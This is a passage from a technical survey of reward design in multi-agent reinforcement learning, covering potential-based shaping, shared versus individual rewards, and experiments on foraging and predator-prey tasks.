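Grześ gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent coming from a state with potential 0 earns 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore earns more from the ending with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is.

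Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step does not solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between routes. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. A time limit can end an episode in any state, so the same state may have its normal potential in one episode and zero potential in another that ends there.

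For a gathering team, this means that the last step cancels the rewards for all the items the team holds. Making the potential negative doesn't get around this. Suppose the potential is minus the number of missing items, so it starts at −5 and reaches 0 when the team has everything. A successful team then loses nothing on its last step, but a team that runs out of time with one item missing must gain 1 on its last step because its potential goes from −1 to 0. Shaping again adds the same total to every episode.

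### Four loose items or the goal

In an example gathering task, reaching the goal earns 1 and γ is 1. Route A collects four loose items but misses the goal, while route B collects one item and reaches the goal.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | 0 | 1 |
| Goal reward plus 1 per new item | 4 | 2 |
| Shaping rewards for picking up items | +4 | +1 |
| Shaping reward when the episode ends | −4 | −1 |
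| Goal reward plus shaping | 0 | 1 |

Under the plain incremental reward, route A earns 4 and the other route earns 2. Shaping with the number of items held restores the original order, with 0 for route A and 1 for the other. Both methods give the team 1 when it picks up an item, and they differ only at the end, when shaping subtracts those rewards. Without discounting, the plain incremental reward therefore introduces an error of exactly Φ(s_N), the number of items the team holds when the episode ends.

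Designers often reward only new items to prevent loops, but the team can still learn to miss the goal. If a team could earn 1 each time it picked up the same item, it could drop the item and pick it up again for unlimited reward. Rewarding only new items caps the total at the number of items in the task. However, the four items on route A are all new, so the route still earns 4 against 2, and the team still learns to take it.

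### What shaping does for a learner

Rewards that cancel can still help because of their timing. A table-based Q-learner updates its estimates after every step, so the reward for an item affects those estimates long before the episode ends.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with the potentials already in its Q-table. Shaping is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. It is similar to the optimistic starting values that Koenig used to make a goal-only reward manageable, except that the designer can make the guess higher for some states than for others.

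The ideal potential for each state would be the best value achievable from it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that an agent with this potential could choose well by considering only its next reward. But the designer would have to solve the task first to calculate it. Simple potentials are rough approximations, and the number of items held can be a poor one. If a team has committed to the safe policy and holds four items with no chance of a fifth, its state is worth 0 under the goal-only reward, but this potential gives it a value of 4.

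Klassen describes a more careful approximation from the 1999 paper. An agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential is −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where n is the number of stages completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the final square directly. For a fixed t, each flag therefore raises the potential by t/5. This is an incremental reward in the safe form, and its size is based on the task rather than guessed.

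Shaping helps much less with the simplest policy-gradient methods. The shaped rewards from step t to the end of the episode sum to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), where Gₜ is the original return. The agents choose their actions at step t after reaching sₜ, so subtracting Φ(sₜ) works like subtracting a baseline, which changes the noise in the update but not its average. If a team has no chance yet of reaching the goal, shaping doesn't push it towards the items on average, whereas a plain incremental reward does, because no later reward cancels it.

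IPPO and MAPPO fall between these cases. They usually give more weight to rewards that arrive soon after an action and use a learned value estimate for the rest. At first this estimate doesn't account for the shaping reward being deducted at the end, so picking up items seems more valuable than it is and the agents do more of it. This incentive disappears as the estimate improves. Shaping can therefore lead such a team to its first successes, but the guidance fades if those successes don't come.

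### Several agents

In a team, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the proofs concern equilibria. If agent i has its own potential Φᵢ, its shaping rewards add up to −Φᵢ(s₀), whatever it or its partners do. A change of policy that brought the agent no gain before shaping therefore brings none afterwards, so the equilibria are the same.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping of one or more agents' rewards leaves the equilibria unchanged. Lu and colleagues proved the same for general-sum stochastic games, where agents' rewards may differ or even conflict, and allowed each agent a separate potential. They also proved that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the equilibrium in some game.

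Their proof of the converse uses three states. The first agent can go from the start straight to the end or pass through a middle state, and the other agents have no influence on this. Suppose γ is 1 and the designer adds a reward of 1 for entering the middle state, perhaps because it contains an item. If the original task gives 0.5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is better by 0.5 before the addition, and the detour is better by 0.5 after it. An added reward of any size reverses the preference in the same way if the original reward for the direct route is half as large.

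The theorem guarantees only that each plain incremental reward does harm in at least one task. For example, if a team can always collect all five items and there is no discounting, rewarding each item doesn't change which joint policies are best. Designers who want to avoid this harm without checking their particular task can use potential-based shaping.

Giving each agent its own potential can also remove the incentive to race that individual rewards create. Suppose the team shares the goal reward, and each agent's potential is the number of items it has collected. An agent that picks up an item gets an immediate reward that its idle partner does not. But it loses that reward at the end, so it gains nothing lasting by taking items before its partner can. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined potentials with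 difference rewards, which also tie an agent's reward to its own contribution.

The potential must still be reset to zero when an episode ends. Grześ illustrates this with a two-step game that Craig Boutilier devised. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives both agents 9, and a cooperative branch. On the cooperative branch, the agents each choose one of two actions and receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has two equilibrium outcomes, 9 on the safe branch and 10 on the cooperative one. If a designer gives the mismatch state a potential of 30 and does not reset it to zero when the game ends, a mismatch earns 20 without discounting, and failing to coordinate becomes a new equilibrium.

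An incremental reward that preserves the equilibria can still change which one the team learns. In Boutilier's game, a first agent whose partner still acts at random averages 0 on the cooperative branch, so it soon prefers the safe reward of 9. A high potential at the start of the cooperative branch makes the agent try that branch more often, which gives the two agents more practice at matching their actions. Once they match reliably, they earn 10 and have no reason to leave. A low potential there would make them abandon the branch sooner.

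Devlin and Kudenko showed in experiments that shaping changes how agents explore, which can change the joint policy they end up with. They also extended Wiewiora's result to several agents, each learning separately. If the agents choose actions by comparing the values within a state, the team behaves as if the shaped agents had instead started with their potentials in their value tables. According to Devlin and Kudenko, good potentials had made the better equilibrium more likely in earlier applications.

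However, shaping also preserves the poor equilibrium in which both robots ignore a heavy box. If the potential is higher when a robot stands beside the box, a robot that goes there alone gains a little on arrival and loses it on leaving or at the end. During training, the small gain may keep the robot there long enough for its partner to arrive. If the partner never comes, the robot still gains nothing overall from going.

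### Learning the extra reward from rankings

Someone has to choose the potential using knowledge of the task. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) describes a system that learns a more frequent reward by itself. It relies on total-order equivalence instead of potentials. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense if they rank every pair of episodes in the same order. Abboud and Gal prove that the game keeps its equilibria if each agent's new reward is equivalent to its original one, whatever fixed policies its partners follow.

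The proof applies only to deterministic settings, and the safe and risky policies show why. Suppose one reward gives 5, 4 and 2 for collecting five, four and two items, and another gives 10, 4 and 2. Both rank every pair of episodes the same way. The safe policy earns 4 under both, but the risky policy averages 3.5 under the first and 6 under the second. When chance affects the outcome, the best policy depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on their order. IPPO and MAPPO train agents that choose actions partly at random, so an agent's partners can make even a deterministic environment look random to it.

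Training in ARMS alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn from the current version of the new reward, which replaces the original one. In the second, the system samples pairs of 16-step segments from the agents' recent experience and trains the neural network that produces the new reward to give a higher total to the segment with the higher original reward. The network takes one agent's view as input and outputs a reward for each of that agent's five possible actions. This training makes the network's ranking approximately right on the sampled segments, but the theorem requires an exact ranking of whole episodes.

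Abboud and Gal tested the system on grids where 8, 16 or 32 agents each travel to a target, receive a new target on arrival, and try not to get in one another's way. A route planner marks waypoints towards each target, and an agent earns 0.01 for each waypoint it enters. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal delivered the accumulated reward every 20 steps, which makes it a delayed incremental reward rather than a goal-only one.

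During training with 16 agents and IPPO, teams accumulated about 2,156 in waypoint rewards with ARMS, 1,307 with a distance-based potential, and 1,213 without shaping. ARMS brought no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step.

But the waypoint reward was a bad measure of the task. Under the same settings, the 16 agents reached 0.002 targets per step, or about one target in two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal explain that an agent could collect a small reward on half its moves by going back and forth. When they made the agents explore more, the figure rose to 0.031 per step, or about eight targets per episode for the whole team. These figures cover only ARMS, so we can't tell from them whether the other teams reached more targets or fewer.

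With the higher level of exploration, the ARMS agents also collided less on 50 maps they had not trained on. Teams of 16 had about 2.0 collisions per step, compared with 3.0 for the distance potential and 2.9 without shaping. The agents seem to have learned something about avoiding one another from the new reward. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because nobody checked whether the learned reward kept the equilibria.

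### Credit scores as potentials

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gets its potentials from a large multimodal model, an AI model that accepts both images and text. During training, the system shows the model the camera views of two robots at a time and asks which robot is contributing more to the team. A statistical method combines the answers into a score for each robot. The system converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, uses each robot's share as that robot's potential, and sets the potential to zero when the episode ends.

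The scores change during training, but early proofs assumed that a state's potential stays the same. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the results to changing potentials. The terms still cancel as long as each step subtracts what the previous step added. If a state's potential was 3 when the agent entered it, the agent must lose 3 when it leaves, even if the designer has since raised the potential to 5.

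In the Collect Ball task, four robots have to collect all the red balls in a room. The team receives 1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. Robots drop out when their batteries are empty and return later. After 50 million steps, MAPPO succeeded in 3% of episodes without shaping and 46% with the potentials. In a task that requires three robots to herd sheep through a gate, the success rate rose from 6% to 68%.

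The learning algorithm was the same in each pair, so the improvement comes from the shaping. But this isn't evidence for rewarding each ball, because a robot gains only when the model's rating of its usefulness rises relative to its teammates'. The shares add up to 1, so four robots rated equally useful each have a potential of 0.25, however many balls they have collected. The potentials also add outside knowledge, because the model learned about rooms and balls from other data. Its ratings agreed with a detailed progress measure about 70% of the time.

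*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that trained simulated football teams using a score for the team as a whole. The system turned each state into an image and measured how well it matched a sentence describing good play, such as one about cooperative attacking. This match was the potential, which was again set to zero at the end. Wang and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that it did worse on all three of their robot tasks.

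### Limits of the proofs

The proofs compare policies by their true expected returns, so they reveal little about what a team will have learned when training stops. In theory, multiplying a potential by any constant leaves the best policies unchanged, but in the Collect Ball task the success rate was 33% with a multiplier of 0.03, 47% with 0.5 and 39% with 5. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

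The link between shaping and starting values also doesn't hold for a neural network, because updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary added rewards on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. This helps a designer who has to guess that size, though the experiment involved a single robot, not a team.

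Shaping also cannot widen the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, because any potential subtracts the same Φ(s) from both values. In the 60-state corridor that Sowerby and colleagues studied, the gap at the start would still be 0.0024. A network with errors larger than that may keep choosing the wrong action even though the proof applies.

Finally, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the original reward is badly chosen. If the five items are the parts of one machine, four parts are useless, and the goal-only reward correctly gives the risky policy a higher expected return. If they are five food parcels, most people would rather have four for certain than an average of 3.5. The risky policy still has the higher expected return under the goal-only reward, so a team that learned perfectly with potential-based shaping would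 follow it and deliver fewer parcels on average.

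## Experiments with gathering tasks

Most experiments with gathering tasks give a reward for each item gathered and vary either the learning algorithm or which agents receive the reward. They therefore provide direct evidence about how to assign credit between agents, but only indirect evidence about how a team would perform with a goal-only reward.

### Four rewards for the same resources

Maisonhaute and colleagues ran an experiment in which agents collect resources from production units with limited stock. At every step, an agent chooses a unit, travels to it and tries to collect one resource. The resource gives a reward of 0, 3, 5 or 30, and the trip carries a penalty of up to 1.5. The most valuable resources are scarce, so agents have a reason to compete for them.

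An agent's raw reward, r̄ᵢ, is the sum of the amounts it earns in one step. A separate module converts the raw rewards into the rewards the agents learn from, and the experiment changed only this module.

| Reward | What agent i receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | r̄ᵢ | Lowest total and fewest resources, but a more even split between agents |
| Fully cooperative | The average of all the agents' raw rewards | Highest total and most resources, but one agent always took the resource with the smallest positive value |
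| Fair mixed | (1 − δ)r̄ᵢ + δr̄_min, where r̄_min is the lowest raw reward and δ is between 0 and 1 | Similar to independent |
| Logistical | r̄ᵢ, with a penalty when agents request too many resources | In between: two agents competed for the most valuable resource and the third took the next best |

The agents learned separately by Q-learning and did not communicate. At first they chose actions at random, and the share of random choices fell to about 5% after 1,000 episodes. Maisonhaute and colleagues repeated each version with ten random seeds and published the results as curves, which show how the rewards ranked but not the exact totals.

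A simplified version of the task explains this order. Suppose that at every step, each of three agents can choose one of three resources, which are worth 30, 5 and 3. If more than one agent chooses the same resource, one of them, picked at random, gets it and the others get nothing.

With independent rewards, all three agents go for the resource worth 30, and each earns 10 on average. An agent that switched to the resource worth 5 would earn less, so none switches and the team earns 30 per step. With the cooperative reward, the first agent to switch to the resource worth 5 raises the team's total to 35, and a second agent that switches to the resource worth 3 raises it to 38. The team then collects all three resources, but one agent collects only the resource worth 3.

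The fair reward has no effect here. While at least two agents compete for the 30, one of them gets nothing, so r̄_min is zero and every agent receives its raw reward multiplied by 1 − δ. Scaling all the options equally leaves the agents' preferences unchanged. Maisonhaute and colleagues instead explain the lack of effect by saying that selfish agents already ended up with balanced rewards.

Now suppose the logistical penalty subtracts 8 from each competing agent's reward. Three competitors would average 10 − 8 = 2, so one leaves for the 5. The remaining two average 15 − 8 = 7, which is more than the 3 they could get by leaving, so they keep competing. The same pattern appeared in the experiment.

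The experiment is good evidence that who receives a reward can change what a team does, because everything else stayed the same. The cooperative reward's high total is less surprising, since the agents were trained to maximise that total. It is more informative that three separate learners managed to do so even though a shared reward makes it harder to tell how much each agent contributed. But the team was small, and each choice produced its reward in the same step. All four rewards also arrived at almost every step, so the experiment did not test whether agents can learn from rare rewards. The same paper's two-hunter experiment doesn't test this either, because it keeps the reward fixed.

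### Level-based foraging

Many studies of gathering use a grid game called level-based foraging. Each agent and each item has a numeric level. An agent can move in four directions or try to load an item in a neighbouring square. Loading succeeds if the levels of the agents loading the item add up to at least the item's level.

The task names describe their settings. For example, 10x10-3p-3f is a 10×10 grid with three agents ("players") and three items ("food"). The ending "-coop" means that all the agents are needed to collect each item, and the prefix "2s" means that agents see only two squares in each direction.

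The usual reward makes each item worth its share of the total level of all items, and the agents that load it divide this amount in proportion to their own levels. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this rule, with two agents and five items on a 9×9 grid. As a formula, agent i receives

rᵢ = (F / F_total) × (ℓᵢ / ℓ_loaders)

Here F is the level of the collected item, F_total is the sum of all items' levels, ℓᵢ is the agent's level, and ℓ_loaders is the sum of the loading agents' levels.

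If agents of levels 1 and 2 load a level-3 item together, and the level-1 agent then loads a level-1 item alone, the items' levels add up to 4.

| Event | Individual reward, level-1 agent | Individual reward, level-2 agent | Shared reward to each | Goal-only reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both load the level-3 item | 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The level-1 agent loads the level-1 item | 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
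| Whole episode | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The individual rewards add up to 1 whenever a team clears the grid. If time runs out after the first item, the team earns 0.75 from the incremental reward and nothing from the goal-only reward.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers change the rules. In *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent's reward is the item's level divided by the agent's level. If agents of levels 1 and 3 load a level-3 item together, the weaker one earns 3 and the stronger one earns 1. The usual formula gives the stronger agent three times as much as the weaker one.

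*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes test tasks in which an agent loses 0.1 whenever it tries to load an item and fails. In the example above, the level-1 agent gains 0.25 if its partner loads the level-3 item in the same step and loses 0.1 otherwise. Counting only this immediate reward, the agent gains on average from trying only if its partner joins in more than 0.1/0.35, or about 29%, of the time. An untrained partner rarely joins in, so the penalty can lead agents to avoid items that require cooperation before they have learned to load them together.

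### When even the first item is too rare

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including seven foraging tasks. All agents received the same reward. They class the foraging rewards as sparse, but less sparse than those in a warehouse task where robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. Both tasks give incremental rewards, but they differ in how many correct actions a team has to complete before each one.

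A rough calculation shows how rarely agents acting at random can collect a first item. Suppose agents on an 11×11 grid are equally likely to be on any square and choose at random among six actions: four moves, loading and waiting. They would load an item that needs two agents about once in 43,000 steps, and one that needs three about once in 15 million.

Papoudakis and colleagues trained algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as QMIX, for 2 million steps on each foraging task. In 2 million steps, random agents would load a given item that requires two agents about 47 times, but would probably never load one that requires three. They trained IPPO and MAPPO for 20 million steps because these algorithms learn only from fresh experience. In 20 million steps, random agents would still load a given item that requires three agents only about once.

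With two items that each need two agents, and episodes of 25 steps, a team acting at random collects at least one item in about one episode in 860, and both in about one in 2.9 million. An incremental reward could therefore help this team begin to learn, but a goal-only reward almost certainly could not. If each item needs three agents, the team is unlikely to receive either reward often enough to learn.

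*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) presents a method in which each agent learns from its teammates' experience as well as its own. The update gives more weight to a teammate's action if the learner would have been more likely than the teammate to choose it. On the easiest foraging task, this method did no better than independent learning. On the largest grid, independent learners showed no sign of learning, while agents that shared experience learned to collect some of the items.

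Both groups received the same individual reward for each item, so the improvement came from making more use of each rare success. When one agent finds an item, teammates that received no reward can still learn how it reached the item, which they would not learn from a shared reward alone.

The comparison with QMIX is harder to interpret because both the algorithm and the way rewards were assigned to agents changed. QMIX requires a single reward for the whole team, so Christianos and colleagues gave it the sum of the individual rewards. To check whether a shared reward alone would prevent learning, they gave one to independent learners on the easiest warehouse task. Those agents still learned, but a shared reward could still cause problems on harder tasks.

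Three years later, *TAPE* (2023) introduced a method that limits how much an agent's learning depends on its teammates' poor actions. Of the methods tested on a 15×15 grid with four agents and five items, only this one and PAC learned to collect items. The others, including QMIX, did not.

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that on its 11×11 foraging tasks, every competing method earned zero reward throughout training, while the paper's own method found some items. So even incremental rewards can be too rare for established algorithms to learn from. But researchers who introduce a new method have a reason to choose tasks where older methods fail, so this result doesn't show how current algorithms perform on foraging in general.

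### Shared or individual rewards

Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, questioned the common assumption that a cooperative team needs a shared reward. In one version of foraging, each agent received the sum of everyone's rewards, usually called a "joint" reward in papers on this topic. In the other, only the agents that loaded an item were rewarded.

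The study used a 10×10 grid with three agents and three items, and an 8×8 grid with two agents and two items, each of which both agents had to gather together. Each grid had two versions, one where agents saw the whole grid and one where they saw only two squares in each direction, making four tasks. Atrazhev trained seven algorithms with ten random seeds, using episodes of 25 or 50 steps.

He also searched for good settings separately for each reward, so neither reward was disadvantaged by settings chosen for the other. However, the runs being compared can therefore differ in their settings as well as their reward.

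| Algorithm | How it learns | Effect of switching to individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Independently | Gained on every task except the 8×8 grid with a full view |
| IA2C | Independently | Lost |
| IQL | Independently, by Q-learning | Unclear, because the reported results conflict |
| MAPPO | As IPPO, with a team-wide value estimate | Gained |
| MAA2C | As IA2C, with a team-wide value estimate | Lost |
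| QMIX | By combining the agents' values flexibly | Gained, with the highest peak return on all four tasks |
| VDN | By adding the agents' values together | Lost |

IQL's entry is unclear because its returns with individual rewards are described as higher in one part of the results and lower on the larger grid in another. One sentence also reverses the direction of VDN's change, but individual rewards made VDN worse according to both the discussion and the conclusions.

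IPPO and MAPPO both did better with individual rewards, while IA2C and MAA2C both did worse. Centralised training doesn't explain this split, because each pair has one algorithm that uses it and one that doesn't. The pairs differ in how they update their policies. IPPO and MAPPO use each batch of experience for several updates and limit how far each update can change the policy, whereas IA2C and MAA2C make one update per batch without that limit.

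Atrazhev attributes these results to variability in the temporal-difference error, which the algorithms learn from. This error is the gap between an earlier value estimate and a newer one that includes the latest reward. He found that individual rewards made it more variable. With shared rewards, the value estimates in IPPO and MAPPO settled within about 100 episodes. The errors then became too small to move the agents away from a mediocre policy, whereas the larger errors from individual rewards kept them improving. In IA2C and MAA2C, the extra variability made learning unstable.

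He suggests that the shared reward had been giving VDN information about coordination. VDN adds up the agents' values without access to the full state, and with individual rewards it settled quickly on a poor policy. QMIX uses the full state when it combines the values, which may be why it could manage without the information from the shared reward.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The explanation requires more variability to help some algorithms and harm others, and individual rewards made IQL's learning signal less variable. Statistical tests found many differences in variability between the two rewards, but they cannot show that these differences caused the changes in return. Atrazhev proposes testing the idea on a simpler task that researchers can solve exactly.

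Half of the tasks are also a weak test of credit assignment between agents. On the 8×8 grid, no agent can earn anything unless both load the item, so individual and shared rewards arrive in the same steps. If the agents have levels 1 and 2 and both items have level 3, each item gives them 0.17 and 0.33 under individual rewards, or 0.5 each under a shared reward. IPPO's gain on the limited-view version therefore can't come from distinguishing a working agent from an idle one. It may come from the size of the rewards or the choice of settings.

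On the 10×10 grid, one agent can collect an item while another does nothing useful, so better credit assignment could explain some of the gains. But with only three agents, teammates add only modest noise. If the agents' collections vary equally and independently, each agent's two teammates account for two-thirds of the variance in the shared reward. Larger teams would provide a stronger test of this explanation.

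Atrazhev also compared individual and shared rewards on a task in which agents control batteries to manage a district's electricity use. MAA2C with individual rewards did best on several measures, while MAPPO did better with shared rewards. In the foraging experiments, by contrast, individual rewards had harmed MAA2C and helped MAPPO. The better reward therefore depends on the task as well as the algorithm.

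Foraging may also suit individual rewards better than the resource-collecting task does. In foraging, two agents that race to the same item waste some time, but the item counts toward the team's score whoever takes it. In the resource-collecting task, agents that compete for one valuable unit leave other units uncollected at every step.

### Scores that do not count completed tasks

The foraging score is the average fraction of items collected, weighted by level. Teams with the same score, even a high one, can earn a goal-only reward at very different rates. With three equal items, a team could average 0.67 by clearing the grid in two-thirds of episodes and collecting nothing in the rest, or by collecting two items in nearly every episode and almost never clearing the grid.

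A high average score narrows the range of possible completion rates. With three equal items, an average of 0.9 means the team clears the grid in 70% to 90% of episodes. With five items, an average of 0.8 is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 80%.

By this score, the safe policy that always collects four of five items gets 0.8 and the risky policy gets 0.7. A foraging benchmark would therefore rank the safe policy higher, which matches the ranking under the incremental reward but not under the goal-only reward.

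The comparison also depends on how researchers summarise a training run. Papoudakis and colleagues tested each algorithm 41 times during training and reported both the highest average return in any test and the mean across all tests. A reward that helps a team find its first items sooner can raise the mean without improving the final policy. The highest return stays the same even if performance later collapses. To show whether an incremental reward helps a team collect every item, researchers would also have to report how often the team does so at the end of training.

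## Experiments with capturing a moving target

Researchers often penalize failed capture attempts, so a hunter that strikes alone may lose points for its team as well as a few steps. A forager that reaches a heavy item alone loses only the steps. The penalty is a negative incremental reward because it depends on each attempt, not only on the capture. Under some conditions, it stops hunters from learning to capture the target at all, even when a competent pair could do so easily.

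### Why hunters learn to wait

Suppose two hunters stand beside a prey. Each can hunt or wait, and both receive the same reward.

| | Partner hunts | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 10 | −c |
| **Agent waits** | −c | 0 |

Hunting together is the best outcome whatever the penalty c. But early in training the agent's partner is still exploring. If the partner hunts 20% of the time and c is 10, the agent's two actions are worth

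hunt: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6

wait: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

so the agent learns to wait. Its partner faces the same numbers and learns to wait too. If c is 0, hunting is worth 2 and waiting 0, and the agent learns to hunt.

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. The agent rates an action by its average result over whatever its partner happens to do, so an action that does little harm with a clumsy partner can beat one that does very well with a good partner. *UneVEn* (2020), which credits the idea to work by Panait and colleagues from 2006, derives the condition for it in a similar hunt with two agents and a stationary prey. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is the better choice when

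10p − c(1 − p) > −cp, or c < 10p / (1 − 2p) for p below ½

With p = 0.2, the threshold is 2/0.6, or about 3.3. (The published condition has an extra constant for rewards later in the episode.) If the partner hunts more than half the time, no penalty can make waiting better, because a waiting agent incurs the penalty more often than a hunting one.

The penalty threshold changes as the agents learn. With c = 3, hunting is worth −0.4 and waiting −0.6, so a pair that starts out hunting 20% of the time should learn to hunt, although a run of bad luck can hide such a small difference. If the partner's hunting falls to 10%, the threshold drops to 1.25, and at 5% it is about 0.56. Two hunters that have drifted towards waiting therefore keep each other waiting, even under a penalty that would not have stopped them from learning to hunt at the start.

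Cooperation is more fragile when a capture requires more hunters. If a capture requires three hunters, the team receives a penalty c whenever some but not all of them hunt, and each partner hunts 20% of the time, the threshold for c is about 0.67.

A goal-only reward has c = 0, so the hunters can't learn to wait from lone attempts. They can learn to wait from an incremental reward, even without penalties, if the team can earn it without cooperating. Suppose a hunter that doesn't join the hunt can catch a rabbit worth b to the team. Going for the large prey is then better only if 10p > b. With p = 0.2, the hunters will choose any rabbit worth more than 2. If each rabbit is worth 3, they earn 6 together instead of the 10 they could have had.

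Better credit assignment between agents doesn't solve this. With c = 10, the difference reward for hunting is 10 − (−10) = 20 if the partner hunts and −10 if it doesn't, which averages −4. The difference reward for waiting is 0, so waiting is better by 4, as it is under the shared reward. Penalising only the agent that hunts alone makes the problem worse, because waiting then carries no penalty and the threshold for c falls from 3.3 to 2.5.

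### Predators that stop trying

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) tests the effect of penalizing lone capture attempts on a 10×10 grid with eight predators and eight prey. Each predator sees a 5×5 area around itself and can move in four directions, stay still, or try to catch an adjacent prey. With a penalty of 2 for lone attempts, QMIX, independent Q-learning and value-decomposition networks (VDN) all ended with a return of 0, the same as a team that never tries to catch anything. The trained predators had stopped trying to catch prey, so they no longer encountered the reward for a joint catch. Without the penalty, VDN did as well as the paper's own method, which adds a value for each pair of agents' actions to VDN's sum of individual agents' values. The task and algorithm were otherwise the same, so the penalty caused VDN's failure.

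A penalty of 2 is close to the threshold given by the formula above, even though it is small compared with the reward of 10 per prey in later versions of this task. The threshold is 2.5 if the partner picks evenly among six actions, and 2 if it tries to catch only once in seven actions. On the grid, the partner must also be next to the same prey, which makes a joint catch even rarer.

*CURO* (2022) reports the same result with a reward of 10 per prey and the same penalty. QMIX never reached a positive return. When a capture needed three predators, the three value-based methods tested for comparison learned nothing useful, but CURO's own method, which trains the agents on easier tasks before the hard one, still succeeded. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that when learning fails in a similar hunt, the predators typically crowd into a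 corner and stop exploring.

One family of remedies reduces the effect of bad results on learning so that agents don't abandon cooperative actions too early. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this approach through distributed, hysteretic and lenient Q-learning. A hysteretic learner uses one learning rate for results that are better than expected and a lower one for results that are worse. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01 in the example with c = 10, the estimate for hunting settles around 4.3 instead of −6, and the estimate for waiting around −0.2, so the agent now hunts. However, the learner can't tell a clumsy partner from bad luck, so it will also overrate a chase that fails four times in five because the prey is too quick.

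Success in these hunts does not always show that a method has overcome relative overgeneralisation. The method in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also beat every competing method in a standard predator-prey game where agents received 10 for colliding with the prey and nothing otherwise. That game had no penalty for lone attempts, so the method's lead there may have come from some other strength.

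### Two hunters with a distance reward

In their two-hunter experiment, Maisonhaute and colleagues rewarded each hunter for being near the prey, the opposite of penalising lone attempts. The prey moves at random and doesn't learn. The hunters have a limited view, and an episode ends when both are close enough for a capture or after 100 steps. The paper calls the reward mixed, but each hunter is rewarded only for its own events: 300 for a catch, between 0 and 2 at each step near the prey, and minus half its distance from the prey when it is too far away. A hunter gains by approaching alone whatever its partner does, so the trap described above is unlikely to form.

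The rewards only slightly favour catching the prey promptly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a catch now is worth 300 to a hunter, while a catch one step later is worth at most 2 + 0.99 × 300 = 299. Total reward, one of the three measures Maisonhaute and colleagues recorded, is not discounted, so a team that hovers near the prey before catching it could score higher than one that catches it at once. The other two measures, capture rate and time to capture, do not have this flaw.

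The experiment compared two training methods using this same reward. With DDPG, a learning method for continuous movements, each hunter learned separately, while with MADDPG the value estimates also used information from the other hunter during training. Over ten random seeds, the two methods had similar medians on all three measures, but MADDPG's results varied less from run to run. MADDPG's centralised training may have made little difference to the medians because the distance reward already gave each hunter feedback on how well it was doing.

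A further comparison used the same rewards with another algorithm, PPO, and varied what the hunters shared with each other. Hunters that shared their observations earned more, because only one of them had to find the prey. When hunters did not share observations, even well-trained ones sometimes failed because one of them could not see the prey. Changing the reward would not have given that hunter the missing information. Averaging the hunters' policy parameters also improved the median and made the results more consistent.

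### Who receives the reward for a capture

Other studies keep the reward for a capture and change which pursuers receive it. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) had three pursuers chase an evader that fled by a fixed rule, heading for the widest gap between them when it could. The plane wrapped around at its edges, so the pursuers had no walls to trap the evader against. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one, making it a goal reward with a step penalty. Under the shared reward, each pursuer received the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. Under the individual reward, only a pursuer that made the capture was rewarded for it.

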